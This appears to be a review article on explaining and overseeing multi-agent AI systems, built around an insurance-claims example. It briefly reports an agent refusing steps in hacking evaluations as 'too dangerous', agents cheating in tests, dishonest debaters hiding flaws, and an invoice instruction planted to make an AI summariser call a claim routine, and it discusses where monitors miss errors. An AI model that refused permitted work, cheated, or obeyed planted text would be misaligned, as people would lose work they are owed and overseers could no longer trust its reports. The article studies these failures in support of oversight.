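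Kim and colleagues propose letting a model explain itself in conversation, adapting to what the user already understands. This could help people translate between different kinds of explanation. But Zhu and colleagues point out that the explanation depends on the questions someone asks, which makes it hard to reproduce. Two investigators might get different accounts of the same failure.

In *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023), each subsystem gives symbolic reasons for its behaviour in a common language, and the system combines those reasons into a causal account of the whole. When subsystems disagree, they also use these explanations to justify their behaviour to each other.

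Gilpin's *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection* tried this on a simulation of the 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The camera system kept switching its label for the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The lidar, which measures distances with light, detected a large moving object. A third subsystem reported that the car had been travelling fast and straight.

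The method first turns each subsystem's data into a short symbolic description. A monitor then compares the description with common-sense rules. In this case, the monitor rejected the camera's output, because an object doesn't keep changing from a vehicle into a bicycle, and accepted the other two. Finally, a program called a synthesizer looks for conflicts and settles them using a list of priorities, with passenger safety first and efficiency last. Here it relied on the lidar's output, discounted the camera's, and recommended that the car slow down and veer.

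This deals well with the first obstacle, since "large moving object" and "moving quickly" can appear in the same rule. It deals only partly with the second, because the safety rule compares successive states of the car and wouldn't by itself trace an error back through a long run. There were no overlapping runs, because there was only one car. The evidence is also preliminary, since Gilpin simulated the accident because the data were not public, repeated it three times, and wrote the rules by hand. An insurer whose agents exchange free prose would have to develop its own vocabulary, and the combined account would lose anything the vocabulary had no term for.

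The list of priorities can also settle a conflict without showing which subsystem was right. It makes sense for a car to slow down when the lidar reports an obstacle, even if the report might be false. An investigator who later reads that the system trusted the lidar learns why the car slowed down, but still needs other evidence to know what was on the road. Gilpin notes that several actions may each have a convincing explanation, and suggests choosing among them by simulating the consequences of each action.

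### When majority verdicts conflict

Some systems settle disagreements by voting instead. Suppose three reviewer agents each decide whether a policy covers some damage and whether the claimed amount is right. The insurer should pay only if both answers are yes.

| | Is the damage covered? | Is the amount right? | Should the insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
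| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority verdicts are not. Most reviewers think the damage is covered and most think the amount is right, but most would refuse the claim. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who analysed this problem in 2002, call it the discursive dilemma. They proved that, in general, no voting rule can accept any consistent set of individual judgements, count everyone's judgement equally, treat every question in the same way, and always produce complete and consistent verdicts.

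A designer therefore has to accept one of two problems. If the reviewers vote on the two questions and the control program derives the decision, the insurer pays a claim that two of the three reviewers would have refused. If they vote only on the decision, the insurer refuses the claim but has no reason that a majority accepts.

The explanation "most reviewers found the damage covered and the amount right" is true, but it will lead readers to expect a payment. An accurate explanation of the refusal has to include the facts that the reviewers voted on the decision and that the two who refused had different reasons. The same problem can arise when several models diagnose a failed run and an investigator accepts the majority view on each finding separately.

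The problem isn't especially rare. If each reviewer says yes to each question 80% of the time, independently, then a reviewer says yes to both 64% of the time and yes to only a particular one 16% of the time. The conflict requires one reviewer of each type in the table, in any of six orders, so its probability is

6 × 0.64 × 0.16 × 0.16 ≈ 10%

Reviewers that run on the same model would probably agree more often and produce fewer conflicts.

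### Modular safety cases and enforced contracts

Safety engineers already combine findings about parts in a format called an assurance case or safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as an organised argument that uses evidence to support small claims and uses those claims to support larger ones, up to a claim about the whole system. The argument must also show that anything included but not asked for does no unacceptable harm, such as the rest of a software library that engineers installed to get one function. This helps with the requirement to cover every channel, because an unused function may still affect other parts.

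Some recent work divides the case in the same way as the system. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025), each module of the case justifies one contract, or one step in refining a contract into more detailed ones. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes building a full case as a network of modules that other projects can reuse by substituting their own claims and evidence.

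Contracts can also constrain an agent that nobody understands. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a program called the Airlock, which stands between an agent and its tools. The agent must submit each tool call with a proof that it complies with the contract, and the Airlock checks the proof before carrying out the call. The paper proves that the contract's constraints hold for any agent, including a malicious one, even if nobody examines the agent's reasoning. So far, the paper develops this approach only for one agent under one contract.

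This resembles the approach that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer, which uses simpler, better-understood components to guard the learned ones, so that safety depends on the learned ones as little as possible. It works best when a guard can check what matters without using a learned model itself. For example, a guard could enforce a rule that the insurer must never pay more than the approved sum or pay the same claim twice. But that rule would not have prevented the burst-pipe error, because $3,900 was the approved sum. As *Proof-Carrying Contracts* acknowledges, enforcing a contract can't help if the contract itself is wrong.

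The claims system would therefore need a safety case that mixes proofs about its payment rules with statistics about its models. The two kinds of evidence carry over differently when someone reuses a module. If the insurer reuses its reader for health insurance, the structure of the argument may carry over, but the error rates measured on plumbers' invoices won't, so someone has to measure them again on medical bills. The proof that the payment tool never pays the same claim twice can move with the tool, as long as the new system also gives every claim a unique number.

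## Summaries written by AI for human readers

Safety cases and combined explanations both start from records of what a system did, but large systems produce far more records than people can read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which an AI agent researched and wrote a machine-learning paper, handing work to sub-agents 79 times. The run produced almost 13 million tokens. At roughly three words to every four tokens and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours to read them. Evaluators therefore often have language models read the records and summarize them for people.

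### Summaries of summaries

Long records may not fit into one model's context window either. Hierarchical summarisation deals with this in four steps:

1. Divide the records into groups small enough for a model to read.
2. Have a model summarise each group.
3. Group the summaries and have a model summarise those, repeating until one summary is left.
4. At every step, keep links from the statements in a summary to the records behind them.

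If an AI summarized an insurer's 1,000 case files in groups of ten, then summarized those summaries the same way, it would produce 100 summaries, then 10, then 1. The overseer reads the last one and can follow its links down to a single claim. The links help the overseer check what a summary contains, but not notice what it leaves out.

The method came from factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a large problem by dividing it into small pieces and giving each piece to someone who sees little else. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described a way to train models based on this idea. A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. A second model learns to imitate that person working with copies of the first, and so on, until one model does the work of a tree of delegated tasks.

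*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, applied a version of this to novels. The GPT-3 models it used could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the books they trained on averaged over 100,000 words. A program split each book into passages, and a model summarised the passages, then summarised those summaries. For context, the model also saw earlier summaries from the same level. People rated each summary only against the text the model had received, so they didn't have to read the book. Without splitting the books this way, each rating would have cost over fifty times as much.

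The best model's summaries of 40 popular books from 2020 were on average much worse than summaries written by people, although just over 5% scored 6 out of 7. Ratings for whole books were lower than for any single step, because errors from every level ended up in the final summary. For example, a character in *Pride and Prejudice* is asked for her hand in a dance, but the model was given only part of the chapter and reported a proposal of marriage. Another model answered questions about stories better when given the longer summaries one level below the top than when given the final ones.

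### Current tools

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses the method to look for misuse of Claude when it operates a computer. A request to click a button may come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and the request alone may not show which. One model call therefore compresses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. Another then summarises many interactions together, usually all from one customer, and cites representative examples. The model is given a list of known harms but is also told to report anything else that looks clearly harmful. As a result, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't on the list.

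When Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, they judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. These figures include summaries with minor defects. Sumers and colleagues give no such figures for the second layer, where errors have had more chance to accumulate. They say this layer is harder to measure, but they found it highly reliable in practice.

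Clio, a related Anthropic tool, groups conversations by content instead of by customer (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model notes the topic of each conversation, software gathers similar topics into clusters, and a model writes a title and summary for each cluster. The clusters then form larger groups. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

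The 94% measures how well Clio recovers common topics. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as one case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove that something didn't happen. The ordinary version discards very small clusters to protect users' privacy, though Anthropic's safety staff turn this off.

Other tools start with a question. In Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, a model can check each transcript for one behaviour, such as an agent trying to open files that don't exist. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a second step that groups the results, for instance by cause. Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built with Meridian Labs, runs "scanners" that each look for one thing across thousands of transcripts.

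Transect builds on Inspect Scout. Its timeline combines recorded events, token counts and a model's labels for each phase of work, with links to the transcript. For the agent that wrote a paper, the timeline showed mostly operational work and writing, with little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses. Someone who read only the finished paper could easily have missed that. But Pilditch and colleagues note that the labels for sub-agents, which produced 89% of the tokens in that run, come from the instructions the sub-agents received, which may differ from what they did.

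### How a rare event disappears

Suppose the insurer paid one of its 1,000 claims twice, and each layer of summaries keeps a mention of this with probability 90%. With ten items in a group there are three layers, so the chance that the overseer reads about it is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

For such a detail to have a 90% chance of reaching the final summary, each of the three layers would have to keep it about 96.5% of the time. A million claims would need six layers, and if each layer kept the detail 90% of the time, its chance would fall to 53%. Larger groups would help if the model summarized them just as reliably. With 32 items in each group, 1,000 claims need only two layers, which gives 81%. But a model that has to fit 32 claims into the same space will probably leave out more. A 300-word final summary of 1,000 claims has less than a third of a word for each claim.

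The calculation assumes that each loss happens at random. If so, running the whole process twice would give the insurer a 93% chance that at least one final summary mentions the double payment. But a model may drop certain kinds of detail every time. If it always keeps nine kinds out of ten and never keeps the tenth, three layers would preserve 90% of them, which is more than 73%, but rerunning the process would never recover the tenth kind.

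Details that matter only in combination are even easier to lose. Suppose one record shows the second transfer and another, far away in the pile, shows that the bank was slow that day. If the two are combined only in the final step, each must first be kept through two layers. If each layer keeps a detail 90% of the time, both reach the final step in 66% of cases, and the last summary includes the connection in 59%. But a slow confirmation looks unremarkable by itself, and if each of the first two layers keeps it only half the time, the connection reaches the overseer in 18% of cases. Wu and colleagues describe the same problem in novels, where small signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary.

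Sorting the records before dividing them can therefore help. Anthropic summarises one customer's interactions together, so the model receives the evidence of a click farm all at once. The insurer could group its records by bank and by day, but it would first have to suspect that these mattered.

### Search and random checks

A targeted search checks every original record for something specific, so finding an event doesn't depend on several layers of summaries each mentioning it. Suppose a search for double payments finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of other claims. The table compares this search with the final summary and with a person who reads 50 randomly chosen records.

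| Method | Chance of finding one double payment in 1,000 claims | Chance of finding at least one if there are 50 | Records a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers of summaries | 73% | About 90%, or more if repetition helps | None |
| Targeted search | 90% | Almost 100% | About 21, or 64 if there are 50 |
| Random sample | 5% | 93% | 50 |

If the search and the summaries miss things independently, using both raises the chance of finding a single double payment to 97%.

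A search finds only what someone thinks to look for, and its results depend on the wording. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes an investigation into why an agent was doing unexpectedly badly at hacking exercises. People who read some of the transcripts found that the agent was declining key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". Some clear refusals contained no obvious keywords, so a search for words like "refuse" would have missed them. A model that reads for meaning can do better, but it also makes mistakes, so UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends that people check a sample of its results. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, reports using AI tools of this kind to find agents cheating in its tests.

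Checking records at random is a poor way to find a single event, but it doesn't require a theory about what went wrong. It also measures how reliable the summaries are. If a person compares 50 randomly chosen records with their first-layer summaries and finds no important omissions, the true rate of such omissions is probably below 6%. Anthropic's reviewers read a random sample of interactions as well as the ones a summary cites, because a summary that is wrong about a customer tends to cite the interactions that fit the mistake.

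### When every step looks sound

Following links works well if an error is visible in the part someone checks. Finding the error is harder when a conclusion rests on hundreds of plausible steps and nobody can tell which one is wrong.

Research on debate revealed this problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in short statements while a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. The debaters can focus on the point they disagree about most, so the judge only has to examine a small part of a large argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that when people tried this as debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", in which neither debater can find the faulty step even though both know the conclusion is wrong.

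Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its prime factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but to show which, the honest debater would have to find a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust it. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, where the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones.

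They also give a method for constructing such arguments. The debater chooses a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong, then argues that the claim supports the answer. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has many reasonable-sounding false claims to build on. An AI summary could have a similar problem without any dishonesty if it contains many uncertain inferences about why agents acted and each layer relies on those below it as if they were settled.

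Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only when it has many flaws. Suppose an overseer checks 20 of the insurer's 1,000 claims. A single double payment would make the statement "no claim was paid twice" false, and the overseer would have a 2% chance of finding it. The statement "at least 900 claims were paid only once" is false only if more than 100 were paid more than once, and the overseer would then find one about 88% of the time. The insurer can check the first statement by searching all the claims, because a double payment is easy to recognise. A search doesn't help when nobody can recognise the faulty step in an argument even while looking at it.

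### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out the entire argument for people to check may not be an option either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a short computation for an AI can become so long in human-checkable form that the AI couldn't feasibly produce it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead change the rules of debate so that nobody has to find the flaw:

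1. The prover answers the question and divides the argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for whether those claims are true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover divides that claim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge the last claim directly.

In the final round, the prover's reward is

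s × (verdict − estimator's probability)

where the verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false, and s is +1 if the prover said the probability was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In earlier rounds, the estimator's own probabilities for the smaller claims take the place of the verdict. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither it nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. So the prover gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

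Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest estimator can limit a dishonest prover's reward in this way without needing much more computation than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win, assuming that it can answer every smaller claim correctly and that the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ (rho) if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. A conclusion that needs all ten of its supporting claims to be true has ρ = 10.

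The guaranteed reward for an honest prover shrinks quickly as ρ grows. It is at least

1 / ρ^(d + 1)

where d is the number of layers. With three layers, this is 1/256 for ρ = 4 but only 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each step. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. Dividing arguments in two keeps it low, but an argument with 1,000 parts then needs ten layers instead of three.

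This is a real advance against the specific trick of hiding a flaw, but the result is theoretical. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which a July 2026 revision corrected by changing the definition of stability. The protocol also rejects a correct argument if nobody can find a stable version of it. That is safer than accepting a flawed argument, but it may happen often, since Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check. The result gives designers of AI summaries a reason to ask for a probability with each statement and to be wary of conclusions that a single mistake would overturn.

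### When the analyst shares the system's faults

Little direct evidence shows how reliable AI analysts are beyond single records and common topics. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers who examined the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had so much data that they had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

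Evaluators often compare several models' judgements, or repeated judgements from one model. Pilditch and colleagues include both options in Transect but warn that agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct. To establish that, evaluators need to compare the label with the truth, which usually means a judgement that human experts have validated.

Disagreement between two AI systems can still help people find errors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning conversations were and compared its ratings with the flags from Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. Across clusters of conversations, the ratings and flags had a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the team found that the classifiers often flagged harmless advice on job applications and failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. But the comparison treated Claude's ratings as correct, so it couldn't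 reveal problems that both Claude and the classifiers had missed.

This is especially dangerous when the same model writes the summaries and works in the system. Suppose the insurer's reader misreads 100 of 1,000 invoices. A second model checks its work by rereading the invoices and reporting every amount that doesn't match, but it also misreads 100.

| | Misreadings unrelated to the reader's | The same misreadings as the reader |
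|---|---|---|
| Second model's accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Reader's errors that it reports | 90 or more | 0 |
| Correct amounts that it wrongly reports | 90 | 0 |

The two checking models are equally accurate, but one finds nearly all the errors and the other finds none. The one that finds none may look better to an overseer, because it never raises a false alarm. The insurer could tell them apart by testing each on invoices that the reader is known to have misread, rather than averaging over all invoices.

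Using a different model as the checker should help, but probably not enough. In experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues, when at least one of two agents on the same small model failed, both failed 90% of the time. Using another company's model for the second agent reduced this only to 79%. Any checking model also needs the right information. If it is given the amount field but not the invoice, it will report $4,150 for the burst-pipe claim, no matter how well it reads.

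The records themselves can also mislead an analyst. An invoice might contain a sentence instructing any AI that reads it to describe the claim as routine. Sumers and colleagues keep their summariser's exact instructions secret to make it harder to attack, but this doesn't remove the risk.

Some checks don't need a model's judgement. Transect's "structural" scanners use ordinary code to extract recorded events, such as messages from a human operator. The insurer could use a few lines of code to list every claim with more than one transfer, and the list would include the double payment even if every model involved had rated it unimportant. Code can't judge whether an assessor's reasoning was sensible, so the insurer would still need people to compare a random sample of claims with the original invoices.

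## What a human overseer needs from an explanation

A person who compares a sample of claims with the original invoices may find a misread amount, but this helps only if they can still do something about it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat oversight mainly as a way of reducing risk. They define an overseer as effective if and only if the overseer has:

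- causal power, meaning the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the risks, the available actions and their likely effects
- self-control, meaning the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risks and give due weight to other people's interests

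An explanation mostly improves epistemic access. An insurer's overseer may learn that the reader wrote 4,150 for an invoice of $1,450, but if the money has gone and nobody can recall it, the overseer has no causal power. A stop button that doesn't work is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Even with a working button and a correct explanation, a claims manager whose bonus depends on speed may still let the payment through.

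Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as weakening both knowledge and power, rather than as a separate condition. An overseer with ten seconds to cancel a transfer can't open the invoice, so even an accurate explanation has to be short enough to use in that time.

On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured overseers' perceptions, so it doesn't show that a real choice would have prevented more crashes. Making overseers answer for their decisions can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after every override may leave wrong outputs alone.

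### The work and its oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the work an AI system does from the work of overseeing it. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, any people who use it and the organisation's rules for the work. The oversight layer has its own task, technology, people and rules. For the insurer, paying claims belongs to the task layer. The oversight layer includes the alerts, the person who reads them, and the policy on who may stop payments.

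Overseers repeat a loop of monitoring the task layer, assessing the risk, deciding what to do, intervening, and monitoring the effects. Gaube and colleagues argue that at least three kinds of oversight need this loop. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a claims manager holds a payout. Systemic oversight looks for patterns over weeks, as when an engineer notices that handwritten invoices cause more errors. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, such as the insurer's promise of two independent assessments. One person may do several of these jobs, and an overseer who can't fix a problem can pass it on.

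Monitoring can fail because information is missing, or because people overlook or misinterpret the information they have. With the burst-pipe claim, the overseer's screen might not show the invoice, the overseer might overlook the claim among hundreds that day, or the overseer might take the two matching proposals as confirmation. More explanation would help the overseer interpret the proposals correctly but could make the claim harder to notice.

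Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that each of two overseers might leave a problem to the other. This is evidence that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, though the trials didn't measure whether oversight then prevented more harm.

Real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents. In Anthropic's experiments, agents wrote programs that requested a slot thirty times a second, far too fast for a person to review each request. Someone has to set limits on such a system before it runs. To do that, an overseer needs an explanation of what the agents could do, rather than what they have just done.

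### Which explanation for which decision

Different decisions about the claims system call for explanations at different levels.

| Decision | Useful explanation | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or restrict payments | The system misreads the amount on about 9% of handwritten invoices and 1% of printed ones, and pays accordingly | Whole system |
| Repair the system | The assessors and the checker all rely on the reader's amount, and none of them sees the invoice | Composition |
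| Replace the reader | The reader swaps neighbouring digits in handwriting, and another reader does so less often on the same invoices | Component |

A whole-system explanation can help an overseer use limited time well. Suppose the insurer handles 400 claims a day, 40 of them with handwritten invoices, and comparing a claim with its invoice takes three minutes. Checking every claim would take 20 hours. Checking only the handwritten ones takes two. At the error rates in the table, the overseer can expect

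40 × 9% = 3.6 errors among the handwritten invoices

360 × 1% = 3.6 errors among the printed ones

Two hours of checking therefore catches about half of the day's errors, if the overseer notices every misreading. Checking 40 random claims in the same time would catch about 0.7 errors on average. Holding back the handwritten invoices would still leave the errors in the printed ones, which are about as numerous because there are nine times as many printed invoices.

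An engineer who wants to repair the system needs to know how its parts depend on one another, including which of them share a model. For example, if the component that reads handwritten invoices and the component that checks its output run on the same model, giving the checker the original invoice may not fix the errors, because it may misread the same handwriting.

To replace the reader, the engineer needs evidence about the reader itself, such as its error rate on known invoices. The engineer also needs some information about how the components work together, because a more accurate reader won't help if the assessors can't use its output format.

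An overseer needs more evidence to restart payments than to stop them. The overseer can reasonably stop them on a suspicion, since a false alarm only delays payments. Before restarting them, the overseer should see that the repair works, for instance in a replay where the system correctly handles the claims it misread earlier.

### From a summary to the records

An overseer who starts with a summary must be able to open the records behind it, because summaries can omit or distort things. The links should lead to the invoice as well as the case file, since nothing in the case file contradicts the misread amount. The overseer also needs the records to act, because a summary like "about seven claims were wrong today" doesn't identify which payments to recall.

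Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, show how software can keep such links between levels. Their framework, presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, covers agents whose programs explicitly represent beliefs, desires and intentions. It starts from a log of events and works upwards:

1. At the implementation level, for developers, the events are those of the programming language, such as receiving a message or selecting a plan. The software explains an event by the closest goal connected to the same intention.
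2. At the design level, for designers, mapping rules turn these events into changes in beliefs, goals and intentions. The software explains an event by its closest cause, so an action follows from a new intention, and that intention from a new goal.
3. At the domain level, for end users and experts in the field, explanations would refer to the system's requirements in everyday terms.

Suppose the insurer's payment tool were such an agent. A developer investigating the double payment might read that a timer triggered the transfer plan again. A designer might read that the agent intended to send $1,200 because it had the goal of paying the claim and believed the payment hadn't arrived. A claims manager would want to read that the insurer paid twice because the bank confirmed late. These levels describe the same agent in different vocabularies, so they differ from the component, composition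 and whole-system levels.

The open-source prototype covers the implementation and design levels. Yan and colleagues leave the domain level, which is meant for end users, to future work. The framework also explains only individual agents. Yan and colleagues think it could extend to language models, but a language model's log contains text, not labelled beliefs, so someone would have to infer the beliefs and could get them wrong.

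Epperson, Fourney and colleagues built AGDebugger, an interactive tool for developers working with teams of language-model agents (*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, 2025). They first interviewed five developers, who found long agent conversations hard to read and wanted to pause and rewind them. The tool's overview shows each message as a small rectangle, and clicking on one opens the full text. A developer can return to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue, which adds a new column to the overview. To allow this, the tool saves each agent's state before every message, but only approximately. For an agent that browses the web, the saved state includes the page's address and scroll position, but not everything the website was doing.

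Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two failed runs by Magentic-One, the team of five agents that also appears in Who&When. Six people first looked for errors, using the full tool on one run and a version without resets or the overview on the other. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although five of the six preferred the full tool. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before editing anything.

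Eight other people then received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Two succeeded, but with so few people, the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. On average, the eight rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 and the overview 4.1. They liked being able to test their ideas, but the study doesn't show that the tool made their diagnoses more accurate. All 14 participants had experience with language models, and the logs were about 6,400 and 7,200 words long, so an insurer's overseer with a much longer log would probably find the task harder.

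### Do explanations improve decisions?

The most demanding standard for oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe is that people and AI together should do better than either alone. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) reviews experiments in which this was hard to achieve.

People may ignore good advice. In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the answer of an AI that was 86% accurate and could change their minds. They were right 55.5% of the time without the AI and 53.9% with it. Buijsman attributes this to their keeping their own answer in 72% of disagreements. That can't fully explain the result, though. If they had switched at random in the other 28%, their accuracy should have risen by

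0.28 × (86 − 55.5) ≈ 8.5 points

Either they tended to switch in the wrong cases, or the AI was less accurate than usual on the reviews they saw.

People may also rely on AI too much. In 2022 Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent less time on the task and did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate. In a 2023 study of 758 consultants by Candelon and colleagues, those using GPT-4 did 40% better at product innovation than those without it, but 23% worse at solving business problems. Giving consultants a short training session made them do even worse on the business problems, where the quality of their answers fell by 29%, compared with 16% for untrained consultants.

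Explanations have often failed to fix this. Buijsman cites several experiments in which people saw which features had mattered to an AI, or which changes would have altered its output, and improved little or not at all. They were also no better at predicting the AI's output for new inputs. Buijsman infers that these methods didn't give people any real understanding, so we can learn little from the experiments about what real understanding would do. This is a fair reading, but it doesn't much help an insurer that has to choose among the methods available now.

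Explanations that make an answer easier to check have had more encouraging results. Buijsman reports that such explanations, designed for the particular task, reduced over-reliance and improved performance in studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025). In a 2024 experiment by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it after its accuracy fell.

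For the burst-pipe claim, an easily checked explanation might show a photograph of the handwritten amount beside the number 4,150. An overseer could compare the two in a few seconds. A paragraph about why the assessments were reasonable would take longer to read and wouldn't reveal the mistake. This is inferred from tests of people taking advice on single decisions, and overseeing many agents at once may be quite different. So the insurer would have to test its display with its own staff, using some claims with known errors.

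### Whether accuracy is enough

Some philosophers deny that a sufficiently accurate system needs to be explainable. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that people can be justified in trusting a result if it comes from a reliable process. They also require the output to be a sensible basis for the decision, so a high test score is not enough. London (2019) points out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work, and argues that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain could leave patients undiagnosed. Krishnan (2020) adds that people can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes, without looking inside the model.

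Buijsman replies partly by accepting accuracy as the standard but applying it to the final decision, which usually depends on people as well as the AI. People may misuse even an accurate system. Explanations also help correct mistakes. A policyholder can challenge the reasoning behind a refusal only if someone can state it, and developers can often fix a fault more precisely if they know its cause.

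The experiments could be used to argue against human oversight, because if people make an accurate system's results worse, perhaps it should decide alone. Buijsman accepts that the argument from outcomes doesn't count against an opaque system that still gives better results despite these difficulties. That leaves open whether the system will remain accurate, and whether people are owed explanations for other reasons. Accuracy can change when the inputs change, as the invoice reader's did when it received only handwritten invoices. Buijsman also cites arguments that people need explanations to pursue their own interests and to hold those with power over them to account, even if explanations don't improve the outcomes.

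He proposes keeping opaque AI but separating its output from the decisions that people must explain. One of his examples is a health insurer described by Zerilli and colleagues in 2019. An AI scores each claim, and the insurer automatically pays those with high scores. An employee assesses the rest without help from the AI, so a person can always explain a refusal. The employees also keep practising their skills. Gaube and colleagues warn that reliance on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it.

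This arrangement protects claimants better than it protects the insurer. The burst-pipe claim would probably have received a high score, and the system would have paid $3,900 without anyone reviewing the claim. The health insurer regularly checks its automatic payments, so it might find such errors later. But it would then need an explanation of the payment, even though no claimant had asked for one.

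### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to do certain things "as appropriate and proportionate", according to adopted wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, so the details depend on the system. The table follows the analysis by Sterz and colleagues, who worked from the text the European Parliament approved in 2024.

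| Overseers must be able to | Condition it supports | Example from the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access | Know that handwriting causes more errors |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Epistemic access and self-control | Keep checking after months of correct payouts |
| Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access | Know that matching proposals may share an error |
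| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control | Change $3,900 to $1,200 |
| Stop it safely | Causal power and self-control | Hold payments without losing track of those in progress |

Article 26 also requires organisations using these systems to make sure overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Whether a system for home-insurance claims counts as high-risk is a separate legal question.

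These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

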